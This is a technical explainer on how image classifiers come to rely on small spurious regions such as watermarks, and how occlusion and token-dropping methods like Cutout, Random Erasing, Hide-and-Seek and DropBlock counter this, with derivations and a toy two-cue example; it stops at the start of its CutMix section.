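# Occluding image regions and dropping tokens in training to reduce reliance on small image regions

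## Why image classifiers rely on small regions

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) until its scores for labelled pictures match the labels. Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training set, and this error doesn't depend on which part of a picture the network used. If an animal's face or a logo in the corner is enough to predict the label, nothing in training forces the network to use the rest of the picture. Such a network can score well on the training set but misclassify a picture in which a fence hides the face or the logo appears with a different class.

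Some training methods try to prevent reliance on small regions by hiding parts of each image, so that the network has to use evidence from the rest. Occlusion methods replace a region's pixels with a fill value such as the mean colour, zero or noise. Other methods delete pieces of the image from the network's input.

### The watermark on the cartons

ImageNet, the standard benchmark for classifiers, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including "carton". Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many carton photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. The watermark predicts the label in the training data, even though it has nothing to do with whether an object is a box.

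A cue of this sort is a shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, put the same idea in terms of decision rules that succeed on test data from the training source and fail on data from elsewhere. The watermark is a local shortcut, since it occupies a small region. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) lists others, among them a watermark on the horse photographs of an older dataset, Pascal VOC, and marks that hospitals leave on chest X-rays. (Shortcuts can also cover the whole image, as a colour tint does.)

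Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images from the same source as the training data. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a clean accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet. Robustness is accuracy under a stated change. For shortcuts, the changes that matter most are a missing cue and a reversed cue, which points to the wrong class.

None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set happens to have the watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly. This alone doesn't show that the model relies on the watermark, because cartons might simply be hard to classify. But when Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

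Much of the fall in accuracy must have causes other than the carton class, because the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Some of the fall may have happened simply because characters were printed over the object, and some may come from other classes that the network learned to associate with watermarks. *Mark My Words* (2023) tested 20 ImageNet networks and found that in one of them, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks.

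Models also differ a good deal in how much text in an image affects them. *MiMu* (2025) calls watermarks a weak shortcut on a smaller version of ImageNet. *SwordBench* (2026) overlaid English words such as "church" on photographs of ten classes. The words lowered the accuracy of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, but not that of DINOv2, which learns from images alone. *SwordBench* explains this by saying that a model trained without text never learns to treat writing as a hint. This explanation seems incomplete at best, since MoCo v3, which also learns its features from images alone, lost 20.7 points in the test by Li and colleagues.

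### How networks read an image

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so they take in wider areas. The network then averages its final feature map over all positions, and a linear layer turns the average into class scores. A strong enough response at a few positions can still raise the average substantially, which is one way a small mark can affect the scores more than a large object does.

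*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image with P = 16 gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a trained linear map turns into a vector called a token. The token represents the patch from then on.

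Tokens don't encode the positions of their patches, so the model adds a position embedding to each token, a trained vector specific to the patch's place in the grid. At the start of training, these embeddings hold no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn this from data. The model also adds a class token to the front of the sequence, an extra trained vector that doesn't correspond to any patch.

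The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the "Base" model) whose main operation is attention. From each token a layer computes three vectors by trained linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i places on token j is

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d),

where d is the length of the key and the sum runs over all tokens. The attention output for token i is the sum of all the values v(j), each multiplied by a(i, j). The layer adds this output to the token and sends the result through a small network that treats every token separately. After the last layer the model reads its class scores off the class token.

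Any patch can therefore influence the class token directly from the first layer, however far it is from the object. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, think this makes transformers more prone to shortcuts than convolutional networks. The watermark results don't clearly support this. The watermark lowered one transformer's accuracy by 8.7 points and ResNet-50's by 26.7, although their clean accuracy was almost the same (75.9% for the transformer). But accuracy on cartons rose nearly as much for the transformer (34 points) as for ResNet-50 (40 points).

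### Saliency maps and their main weakness

To find out which region a network relies on, researchers usually begin with a saliency map, an estimate of how much each image location contributes to the output. The simplest kind uses gradients. Take the score s that the network gives to one class and compute its derivative with respect to every input value, which needs a single backward pass of the kind used in training. The saliency at pixel (i, j) is then the largest absolute derivative among its colour channels:

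M(i, j) = max over c of |∂s/∂x(i, j, c)|.

In a gradient saliency map, bright spots mark the pixels where a tiny change would move the classifier's score most. Li and colleagues used similar maps and saw that ResNet-50 responds to the watermark region in images of cartons.

A saliency map can look convincing without showing what the network used. The gradient measures how the score responds to tiny changes in the image, which can differ from the effect of removing a region. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, so the map partly reproduces the image itself. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows such maps for a handwritten 3, and the 3 is plainly visible in all of them, whichever digit's score the map is supposed to explain. The black background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there and the map almost always takes the shape of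 the digit.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this worry in two ways. The first test compares a trained network's maps with those of the same architecture with random weights, and the second compares them with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps barely change, they cannot be explaining what the network learned. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two popular refinements of the gradient map, among those that failed.

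Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks in these tests were confounded and that some of the failures may be artefacts of the tasks. Their objection weakens the evidence against particular methods, but it doesn't show that the maps are right, and they describe evaluating saliency maps as an unsolved problem. Recent work tends to check the maps by intervening. For example, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, locate shortcuts with such maps, then mask the regions and measure the change in performance.

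### How few pixels are enough

Another method removes pixels directly, without a map. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its answer above a threshold when all other pixels are set to a neutral value, the dataset average. The paper uses a backward search to find this subset.

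1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, run the network, and note the confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal costs the least confidence. Repeat until nothing is left, recording the order.
3. Starting from the fully masked image, restore pixels in reverse order, the last removed first, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

No single pixel in the result is dispensable, although a smaller subset may exist that the search missed.

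*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applies this search to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. A full search takes about 525,000 runs of the network per CIFAR-10 image. An ImageNet image would need about 4 billion, so the paper introduces a faster version that ranks pixels by gradient and masks 100 at a time.

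The subsets that gave three convolutional networks at least 99% confidence on CIFAR-10 averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.14% of the image for 90% confidence, with class averages from 1.1% (bearskin) to 40.0% (English foxhound). Many of the pixels in the ImageNet subsets lay near the image border and showed background rather than the object, such as the plate and table for "pizza", bamboo for "giant panda" and sky for "traffic light".

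Four participants classified 100 CIFAR-10 images reduced to their highest-ranked pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing gives 10%, and people get about 94% on the full images. ResNet18, one of the three networks, scored 94.8% on 5% of the pixels and 95.2% on full images. In the study, such confidence without recognisable evidence is called overinterpretation.

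An image with 95% of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in training, so the network's confidence might result from the unusual input. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone, and these reached about the same accuracy on the subsets of test images. They conclude that the sparse pixels contain real statistical signal.

That is probably partly true, but the first network selected the pixels, and the selection itself may encode the network's prediction. In the study, ResNet20, a smaller network, reached 92.5% accuracy on full images but 94.9% when trained and tested on subsets selected by the stronger ResNet18. It is hard to see how 5% of the pixels could beat the full image unless the selection carried some information about ResNet18's predictions. Random pixels avoid this problem, and a new ResNet18 trained on a random 5% of pixels still reached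 51.3%, about five times chance.

The fact that 24 scattered pixels are enough to classify an image also doesn't mean the network ignores the other thousand when it has them. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% accuracy on the first one's subsets, so many different sets of pixels seem to suffice. The order in which pixels are removed can also differ sharply from their saliency ranking. On ImageNet, the most salient pixels were often removed first. This may be partly due to the method itself, since a pixel that counts strongly against the class has a large gradient, and removing it raises the network's confidence in that class.

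As a remedy, the same study tried input dropout, which sets individual pixels to zero at random. The keep rate (the share of the image left visible) was 0.8 in both training and testing.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, corrupted | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 → 91.02 | 69.44 → 75.46 | 83.98 → 81.88 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 → 94.15 | 75.08 → 80.35 | 88.89 → 86.28 |
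| VGG16 | 93.69 → 91.09 | 74.14 → 80.43 | 86.23 → 81.00 |

*Accuracy in per cent, without and with input dropout, from Carter and colleagues.*

Accuracy on clean images fell by one to three points, but accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions rose by about six. The sufficient subsets also grew, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign of less overinterpretation. But all three networks were less accurate on new photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, with VGG16 losing more than five points. The gain may therefore be largely a tolerance of noise, since randomly missing pixels resemble noise. Dropping isolated pixels also doesn't hide a region, so a watermark stays legible with four in five of its pixels still visible.

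### When a small region is good evidence

Small regions can still be good evidence. Geirhos and colleagues point out that textures and other local structures are highly useful for recognising objects in standard datasets. A small lesion on an X-ray may be exactly what a doctor is looking for. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that detected a metal token that one hospital system placed on its scans. The lesion and the token might cover the same number of pixels, but only the lesion would still indicate disease at another hospital.

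A region's location doesn't reliably show whether it is a spurious cue either. Kang and colleagues remove tokens one at a time and compare the influence of tokens outside the object's bounding box with that of tokens inside it. They treat an outside-to-inside ratio above 1 as a sign of a spurious cue. This test would flag the bamboo behind the panda, but it could easily miss the carton watermark, which lies across the centre of the picture and so is probably inside the box.

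An ordinary held-out test set does not reveal reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, stress that one cannot know in advance whether a shortcut will help or mislead, since that depends on data nobody has seen yet. Researchers can, however, plant a cue and then change it. Dagaev and colleagues drew a line of three coloured pixels in the corner of 30% of their training images, red for one class and blue for the other, and tested with the line in place, absent, and swapped between the classes. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) used a similar test with symbols on chest X-rays, placing each symbol on the X-rays of patients with the condition in one test set and of those without it in another. A model that depends on the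 symbol should score very high on the first set and very low on the second.

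## How hiding part of the input changes what a network learns

Masking changes the quantity that training minimises. Take n training images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let f be the network. Standard training minimises the average loss

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training with masks averages over masks as well as images:

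L_mask = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(m ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − m) ⊙ v), yᵢ)].

The mask m is an array with a 1 at each visible position and a 0 at each hidden one. The symbol ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication, v is the fill value, and E is the average over random masks. Training approximates this average over many passes by drawing a new mask each time an image is used. Token dropping needs no v because the network receives fewer tokens.

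Methods differ mainly in how they choose the mask m. Random masking samples it independently of the image, salient masking derives it from a saliency map, and joint training uses an all-ones mask for half of the copies. The label never changes, so when a mask hides all the evidence for it, the network can only predict from the class frequencies or memorise the image.

How strongly the objective discourages a shortcut depends on how often the mask hides it. Suppose two classes are equally common and a network uses only a watermark to tell them apart. Its loss on intact images can be close to zero. When the mask covers the whole watermark, the network can only guess, and its average loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If this happens with probability h, the total loss is at least 0.69h, and the network can go below that only by learning from the rest of the image. When h is tiny, doing so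 barely reduces the loss.

### Why standard training stops at an easy cue

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with the simplest cue available, which is known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that cue alone. They stacked a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph in each image, pairing zeros with cars in one class and ones with trucks in the other. Either half is nearly enough to tell the classes apart, and GoogLeNet reaches 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

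Four convolutional networks trained on the stacked images used only the digit. To check this, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. Shuffling the photographs did not change how well the networks separated the classes (an AUC of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance). Shuffling the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53.

On synthetic data with one simple cue and many complex ones, the networks used only the simple cue, although they could reach 100% accuracy with the complex cues once the simple one was removed. They relied on the simple cue even when it allowed only 95% accuracy and the complex cues allowed 100%. Ordinary dropout, which zeroes random values inside the network, had a negligible effect at rates of 5% and 10%.

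One explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With labels of +1 and −1 and a network score f, the cross-entropy for one image is log(1 + exp(−yf)). Its gradient with respect to any weight contains the factor

1 / (1 + exp(yf)).

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when f is near zero. Once the shortcut has raised yf to 5, the factor falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The same factor multiplies the gradient for every other cue in the image, even if the network has learned little about them.

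*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines this formally. Let sⱼ be the strength of cue j in the training data and zⱼ the trained network's response to it. Cue i starves cue j if strengthening i lowers the final response to j, that is, if dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0. The paper proves that the stronger of two slightly coupled cues starves the weaker one in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. In a small example with points in a plane, moving the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, made a network with 500 hidden units ignore the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay and dropout all failed to make the network use that axis.

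Real shortcuts usually have exceptions, which complicate the argument because an image that the shortcut misclassifies keeps a large gradient. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that such images come to dominate the gradient once the network has fitted the others, and that this can push a capable model to learn beyond the shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes the opposite outcome. In its experiments another cue predicted the label perfectly, but the trained model still used the shortcut where it worked and overfitted the exceptions. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training hadn't got stuck. The paper attributes the result to gradient-based training with cross-entropy, which tends to find the classifier with the largest margin and so favours a cue with large values, because that cue needs only a small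 weight. The outcome probably depends on how easily the network can memorise the exceptions.

More data may help too, within limits. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, where both the cue a network uses and the errors it leaves must be recorded. In their theory, a network switches from a simple shortcut to a complex cue once the cue shortens the record of errors by more than it lengthens the description, which happens as the dataset grows. If this is right, more data of the same kind wouldn't dislodge a shortcut that is never wrong, because there are no errors to reduce. Masking could help in that case by introducing errors that the complex cue would reduce.

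Simplicity bias isn't always harmful. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker cues can prevent overfitting when the dominant cue also holds in the test data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that the best strength of the bias differs between tasks such as classifying images from a new source and resisting adversarial attacks.

### How masking brings the gradient back

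*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) proves that masking can teach a network cues that it never learns in standard training. Oh and Yun study Cutout, which hides a random rectangle of each training image. They model each image as a row of patches. One patch contains a feature of the image's class, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare.

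Standard training goes through three phases on these data:

1. The network learns the common features quickly.
2. It fits the images with rarer features by memorising their noise, mostly the strong noise patch, because it learns this noise faster than the feature.
3. The loss on these images is now small, so their gradients vanish and the network never learns the rarer features. On new images with these features its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

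With Cutout, some masked copies lack the strong noise patch. The loss on these copies stays high until the network learns the rare feature, so the gradient for that feature doesn't vanish. Accuracy on examples with extremely rare features still ends up at chance, because the network memorises even the weak noise faster than it learns these features, and there are too many weak noise patches to cut them all out. A simulation with 300 examples, three patches each and feature frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5% showed the same pattern.

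The proof covers a two-layer network with two trainable neurons. In it, the easy answer that masking removes is noise found in only one image. A shortcut appears in many images, each of which reinforces it, so it may well be harder to unlearn, although hiding it should restore the gradient in the same way. Oh and Yun also note that a larger cut removes more noise but is more likely to remove the feature, and that a random cut may miss the strong noise.

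### Random dropping as a penalty on weights

In linear regression the effect of random dropping has an exact formula, which Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive as part of a more general result. The model predicts y by x·β = Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ, where the βⱼ are its weights. Dropping keeps each input with probability q, independently of the others, and divides the inputs it keeps by q. The noisy input x̃ⱼ is therefore xⱼ/q with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its mean is xⱼ, and its variance is

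xⱼ²/q − xⱼ² = ((1 − q)/q) xⱼ².

The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. Since the inputs drop out independently, their variances simply add up:

E[(y − x̃·β)²] = (y − x·β)² + ((1 − q)/q) Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ².

Averaged over the training set, this is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of (1 − q)/q times the sum of the squared weights, each scaled by the mean square of its input. Regression with a penalty on squared weights is called ridge regression. The factor (1 − q)/q is 0.25 when the keep rate q is 0.8, 1 when q is 0.5, and 3 when q is 0.25.

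Randomly dropping inputs acts like a squared penalty on the weights, so it spreads weight over related cues. If two inputs of size 1 carry the same information, the penalty is 1 when one of them has a weight of 1, but 0.5 in total when each has a weight of 0.5.

Spreading weight helps when standard training relies on a shortcut, but it can hurt when standard training would have ignored the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ridge regression with a core feature that predicts the target and a spurious feature that is merely correlated with the core one. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation.

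For logistic regression, the linear version of a two-class network, Wager and colleagues obtain an approximate penalty,

½ ((1 − q)/q) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ²βⱼ²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. An input costs little here if it is zero in most examples and goes with confident predictions in the rest. They tested this on simulated data with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. On examples with an active useful input, dropout reached 73% accuracy and an ordinary ridge penalty 66%.

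Wager and colleagues have document classification in mind, where rare and informative inputs are valuable. But a watermark that appears on a few images and gives away the class is also rare and informative, so independent dropping may penalize it only lightly. The formula probably understates this penalty, since the approximation tends to be too low for very confident predictions.

### A toy example with two cues

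The following calculation is a made-up illustration. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut s always equals y, and the wider cue c equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. A linear model predicts y as the sign of a·s + b·c, and training chooses a and b to minimise the expected squared error. The averages of y·c and s·c are both 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations for each training method.

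- **Standard training:** a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.8a + b = 0.8, so a = 1 and b = 0.
- **Random dropping with q = 0.5:** the penalty a² + b² changes the equations to 2a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.8a + 2b = 0.8.
- **Joint training with the shortcut always hidden in the second copy:** a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.8a + 2b = 1.6.
- **Fine-tuning only on masked copies, after standard training:** the shortcut's input is always zero, so its weight has no gradient and stays at 1. The other weight moves to 0.8.

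| Training | Weights (a, b) | Shortcut intact | Shortcut missing | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 0) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Random dropping, q = 0.5 | (0.405, 0.238) | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Joint, shortcut hidden in second copy | (0.53, 0.59) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fine-tuning on masked copies only | (1, 0.8) | 100% | 90% | 0% |

*Accuracy in the toy example. With the shortcut missing, the standard model outputs zero and has to guess.*

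When the shortcut is missing, any positive weight on the wider cue is enough for 90% accuracy, and every masking scheme produces one. A reversed shortcut is much harder to handle because it pushes the prediction toward the wrong class. To overcome it, the weight on the wider cue (b) must be larger than the weight on the shortcut (a), which only joint training achieves.

Random dropping fails this test at every keep rate. As q falls, the ratio of b to a rises towards 0.8 but never reaches it, because dropping treats the two inputs alike and the shortcut is the better predictor on its own. Fine-tuning on masked copies also fails, because it does nothing to lower the shortcut's weight. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) fine-tune this way in *MaskTune* and prove, under idealised assumptions, that the resulting model is at least as complex as the original, but in the toy example this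 doesn't stop the shortcut from dominating.

Joint training succeeds, but it lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 90%, because the model now follows the wider cue whenever it disagrees with the shortcut, and in the training data the shortcut is always right. The wider cue outweighs the shortcut only if more than 45% of all training copies hide the shortcut. With one intact and one masked copy per image, the mask has to cover the shortcut more than 90% of the time, assuming a mask that misses leaves both cues visible.

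The linear model leaves out a good deal:

- It receives the cues as ready-made numbers, while a real network has to learn them from pixels with weights that the cues share. Fine-tuning on masked copies could therefore change a real network's response to the shortcut as well.
- Squared error has a single best solution here, so it doesn't matter which cue the model learns first, and gradient starvation plays no part in the final weights.
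- The data are unlimited, which rules out memorising.
- A hidden cue is exactly zero, whereas a grey square in a photograph is a visible object that the network may react to.
- Each cue is a single input, so the example can't show the difference between a small region and a wide one.

### Missing and reversed shortcuts in trained networks

A network that relies on a shortcut can lose much of its accuracy when the shortcut is missing. Dagaev and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on handwritten digits with a colour shortcut. It reached 99.9% accuracy on coloured test digits but 38.4% on plain ones, whereas the same network trained on plain digits reached 99.6%. The coloured training set also contained the shapes, but the network had learned to use them only poorly.

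*Gradient Starvation* tests a colour shortcut that reverses between training and testing. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, while the paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, reached 68.4% without hiding any of the input. Spectral decoupling replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared outputs, which discourages very confident scores.

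Both networks had learned the colour, since both scored 9.4% on blank images with only the reversed colour. But spectral decoupling also gave shape enough influence to outweigh colour, much as b outweighs a in the toy example. A similar drawback was that training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%. The paper tuned its settings on the test condition, which nobody could do for an unknown shortcut, so 68.4% is probably optimistic.

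### Why the shape of the mask matters

The result of the toy example changes considerably if the wider cue appears in 16 patches, each with the same value, while the shortcut still occupies one. The model can then split the weight b into 16 equal parts, which cuts the penalty on it from b² to b²/16. Random dropping with q = 0.5 then gives total weights of about 0.28 on the shortcut and 0.54 on the wider cue, and the model scores 90% even when the shortcut is reversed. Independent dropping can thus favour a spread-out cue over a local one without using the location of either.

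But this only works for a very small shortcut. If the shortcut fills a 3 by 3 block of patches, its penalty falls to a²/9 and the weights become about 0.78 and 0.16, so the model is wrong on every image with a reversed shortcut. If the mask always hides those nine patches together, splitting the weight among them no longer reduces the penalty, which goes back to a², and the weights return to 0.28 and 0.54.

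The chance of hiding a whole block at random is easy to calculate. If a mask drops D of N patches, the probability that it hides a particular set of k patches is

(D/N) × ((D − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((D − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)).

Some methods, such as PatchDropout, drop a random subset of a vision transformer's patches during training. For the 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, the formula gives:

| Patches dropped | One patch hidden | 2 by 2 block hidden | 3 by 3 block hidden |
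|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 196 (50%) | 50% | 6.1% | 0.16% |
| 147 of 196 (75%) | 75% | 31.3% | 7.0% |

A block of 3 by 3 patches is 48 pixels wide and covers less than 5% of the image. With half of the patches dropped, a mask hides the whole block about once in 620 draws, so in 300 passes over the training set this happens to a given image less than once on average. If a network can recognize a watermark of this size from any one of its patches and uses nothing else, its minimum loss is 0.69h, where h is the probability that the mask hides the whole watermark. That is about 0.001 here, and dropping three quarters of the patches raises it to about 0.05. For a shortcut in a single patch, the minimum loss is 0.35 with half of the patches dropped.

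Hiding one connected region changes these odds without hiding more of the image. A 10 by 10 square of patches, placed at random inside the 14 by 14 grid, hides 100 patches, about as many as dropping half. It always covers a 3 by 3 block near the centre, where the watermark on the cartons lies, but covers a block of that size in a given corner only 4% of the time. A square this large often hides the object as well, and then the network can learn only from the background.

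## Occluding random blocks of the image

Cutout, Random Erasing and Hide-and-Seek hide connected regions of an image during training. All three choose the region at random, keep the label, and leave test images intact. They differ in how they sample the region and what they fill it with.

### How the three methods draw the region

*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes Cutout, which sets one square of fixed size to zero in every training image. The square is centred on a random pixel, so part of it may lie outside the image. On CIFAR-10 the square is 16 pixels wide, half the width of the image. It hides a quarter of the image when it lies fully inside, about 6% when its centre is in a corner, and about 19% on average.

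DeVries and Taylor found that letting the square extend past the edge of the image was critical for good accuracy. They think this is because the network needs some training images that are mostly visible. Keeping the square inside the image but masking only half of the training images worked about as well.

Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point and then fell, eventually below that of standard training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best square was only 8 pixels wide. DeVries and Taylor suggest that the wider context is less useful there because similar classes differ in small details. With the best sizes, Cutout lowered the error of a wide residual network from 3.87% to 3.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 18.41% on CIFAR-100. But choosing the size by clean accuracy may well give a square too small to cover a shortcut.

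Random Erasing varies the size and shape of the region as well. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, use these steps:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the image unchanged.
2. Otherwise, draw an area between 2% and 40% of the image and a ratio of height to width between 0.3 and 3.3.
3. Draw a position for the rectangle. If the rectangle doesn't fit inside the image, go back to step 2.
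4. Set each pixel in the rectangle to its own random value.

Occluding random blocks lowered the error of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 5.17% to 4.31%. When Zhong and colleagues instead dropped 10% of the pixels individually in half of the training images, the error rose to 6.38%. Carter and colleagues also found that input dropout reduced clean accuracy. So the benefit probably depends on hiding a connected region.

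*Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) divides the image into a grid and hides each cell independently, usually with probability 0.5, so it can hide several separate regions at once. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 16 cells of 56 by 56 pixels. The mask can cover a dog's head and hind legs while leaving the body and front legs visible, which a single rectangle can't do. Unlike Cutout, it also hides a corner of the image as often as the centre, but it rarely covers all of a mark that lies where four cells meet.

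In their classification experiments, Singh and colleagues show the network the full image half the time, because they find that it needs to often see all the parts of an object together.

### Choosing the fill value

A network trained on masked images has to work on intact ones, so the fill should disturb its calculations as little as possible. Singh and colleagues use this to argue for the mean colour. Take a filter in the first layer that covers K pixels with colours x₁, …, x_K and has weights w₁, …, w_K, each a vector of three numbers. In a visible region its output is Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ. In a hidden region it is Σᵢ wᵢ·v, where v is the fill colour. If μ is the mean colour of the training set, the average output over visible regions is

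E[Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢ·μ.

With v = μ, a filter inside a hidden region therefore gives its average test-time output. This is approximately true for a filter that straddles the region's edge. Cutout's zeros have the same effect because DeVries and Taylor first subtract the mean from the images.

The argument covers only the average output. The output is constant across a grey square but varies across real parts of a photograph. Later layers are nonlinear, so even their average outputs can differ between masked and intact images.

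Zhong and colleagues tested four fills on CIFAR-10. The error was 4.31% with random values, 4.35% with the mean colour of ImageNet, 4.62% with black and 4.85% with white. The first two differ by an amount well within the variation between runs. This fits the argument of Singh and colleagues, since random values between 0 and 255 average 127.5, close to the mean colour (125, 122 and 114 for the three channels). Even white was better than no erasing (5.17%), so a poor fill seems to reduce the method's benefit but not eliminate it.

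Random Erasing also lowered the error from 75.04% to 56.36% on test images with half of their area covered. But the covered area was filled with random pixels, the same kind of noise the network had seen in training.

The boundary of the missing region can also affect what a network learns. In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the missing region of an image, then reused its features for other tasks. When the region was always a central square, the network learned low-level features tied to the square's boundary, and these didn't generalise well to images with nothing missing.

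Pathak and colleagues then tried covering up to a quarter of the image with either several smaller blocks at random positions or random irregular shapes. Both gave features of similar quality, much better than those from the central square. Since the random blocks still had sharp, straight edges, varying the border's position seems to matter more than disguising it.

A network trained to fill in holes has more reason to follow their borders than a classifier does, because the borders carry no information about the class. Singh and colleagues make this point and report no noticeable artefacts in the first-layer filters of a network trained with Hide-and-Seek, but this doesn't rule out a response to the borders in later layers.

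### DropBlock and CutMix

DropBlock applies the idea of Cutout to the feature maps inside a convolutional network. Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018), in *DropBlock*, pick random seed positions in a map, set a square of side b around each seed to zero, and scale up the remaining values to compensate. To keep a share q of the values in a map of side F, they choose each seed with probability

γ = ((1 − q)/b²) × F²/(F − b + 1)².

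The first factor divides by b² because each seed removes b² values. The second corrects for excluding seeds near the border, where a full square wouldn't fit. With q = 0.9, b = 7 and F = 14, γ is about 0.006. There are 64 possible seed positions, so a map gets about 0.4 squares on average.

DropBlock raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 270 epochs (passes over the training set) from 76.51% to 78.13%, while ordinary dropout reached 76.80% and Cutout 76.52%. Ghiasi and colleagues lower q gradually from 1 during training because hiding a lot at the start hurts learning.

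DropBlock also reports an experiment that dropped features at test time. A network trained by dropping single values lost accuracy quickly when 7 by 7 squares were dropped, while a network trained with squares coped with both. But DropBlock may be less suited to removing a local shortcut than these results suggest. Each feature map gets its own mask, so a region missing from one map usually remains visible in others. DeVries and Taylor give this as a reason to mask the input instead, which removes a hidden object from every later feature map.

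CutMix fills the hole with the same region of another training image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, combine two images x_A and x_B and their labels:

x̃ = m ⊙ x_A + (1 − m) ⊙ x_B

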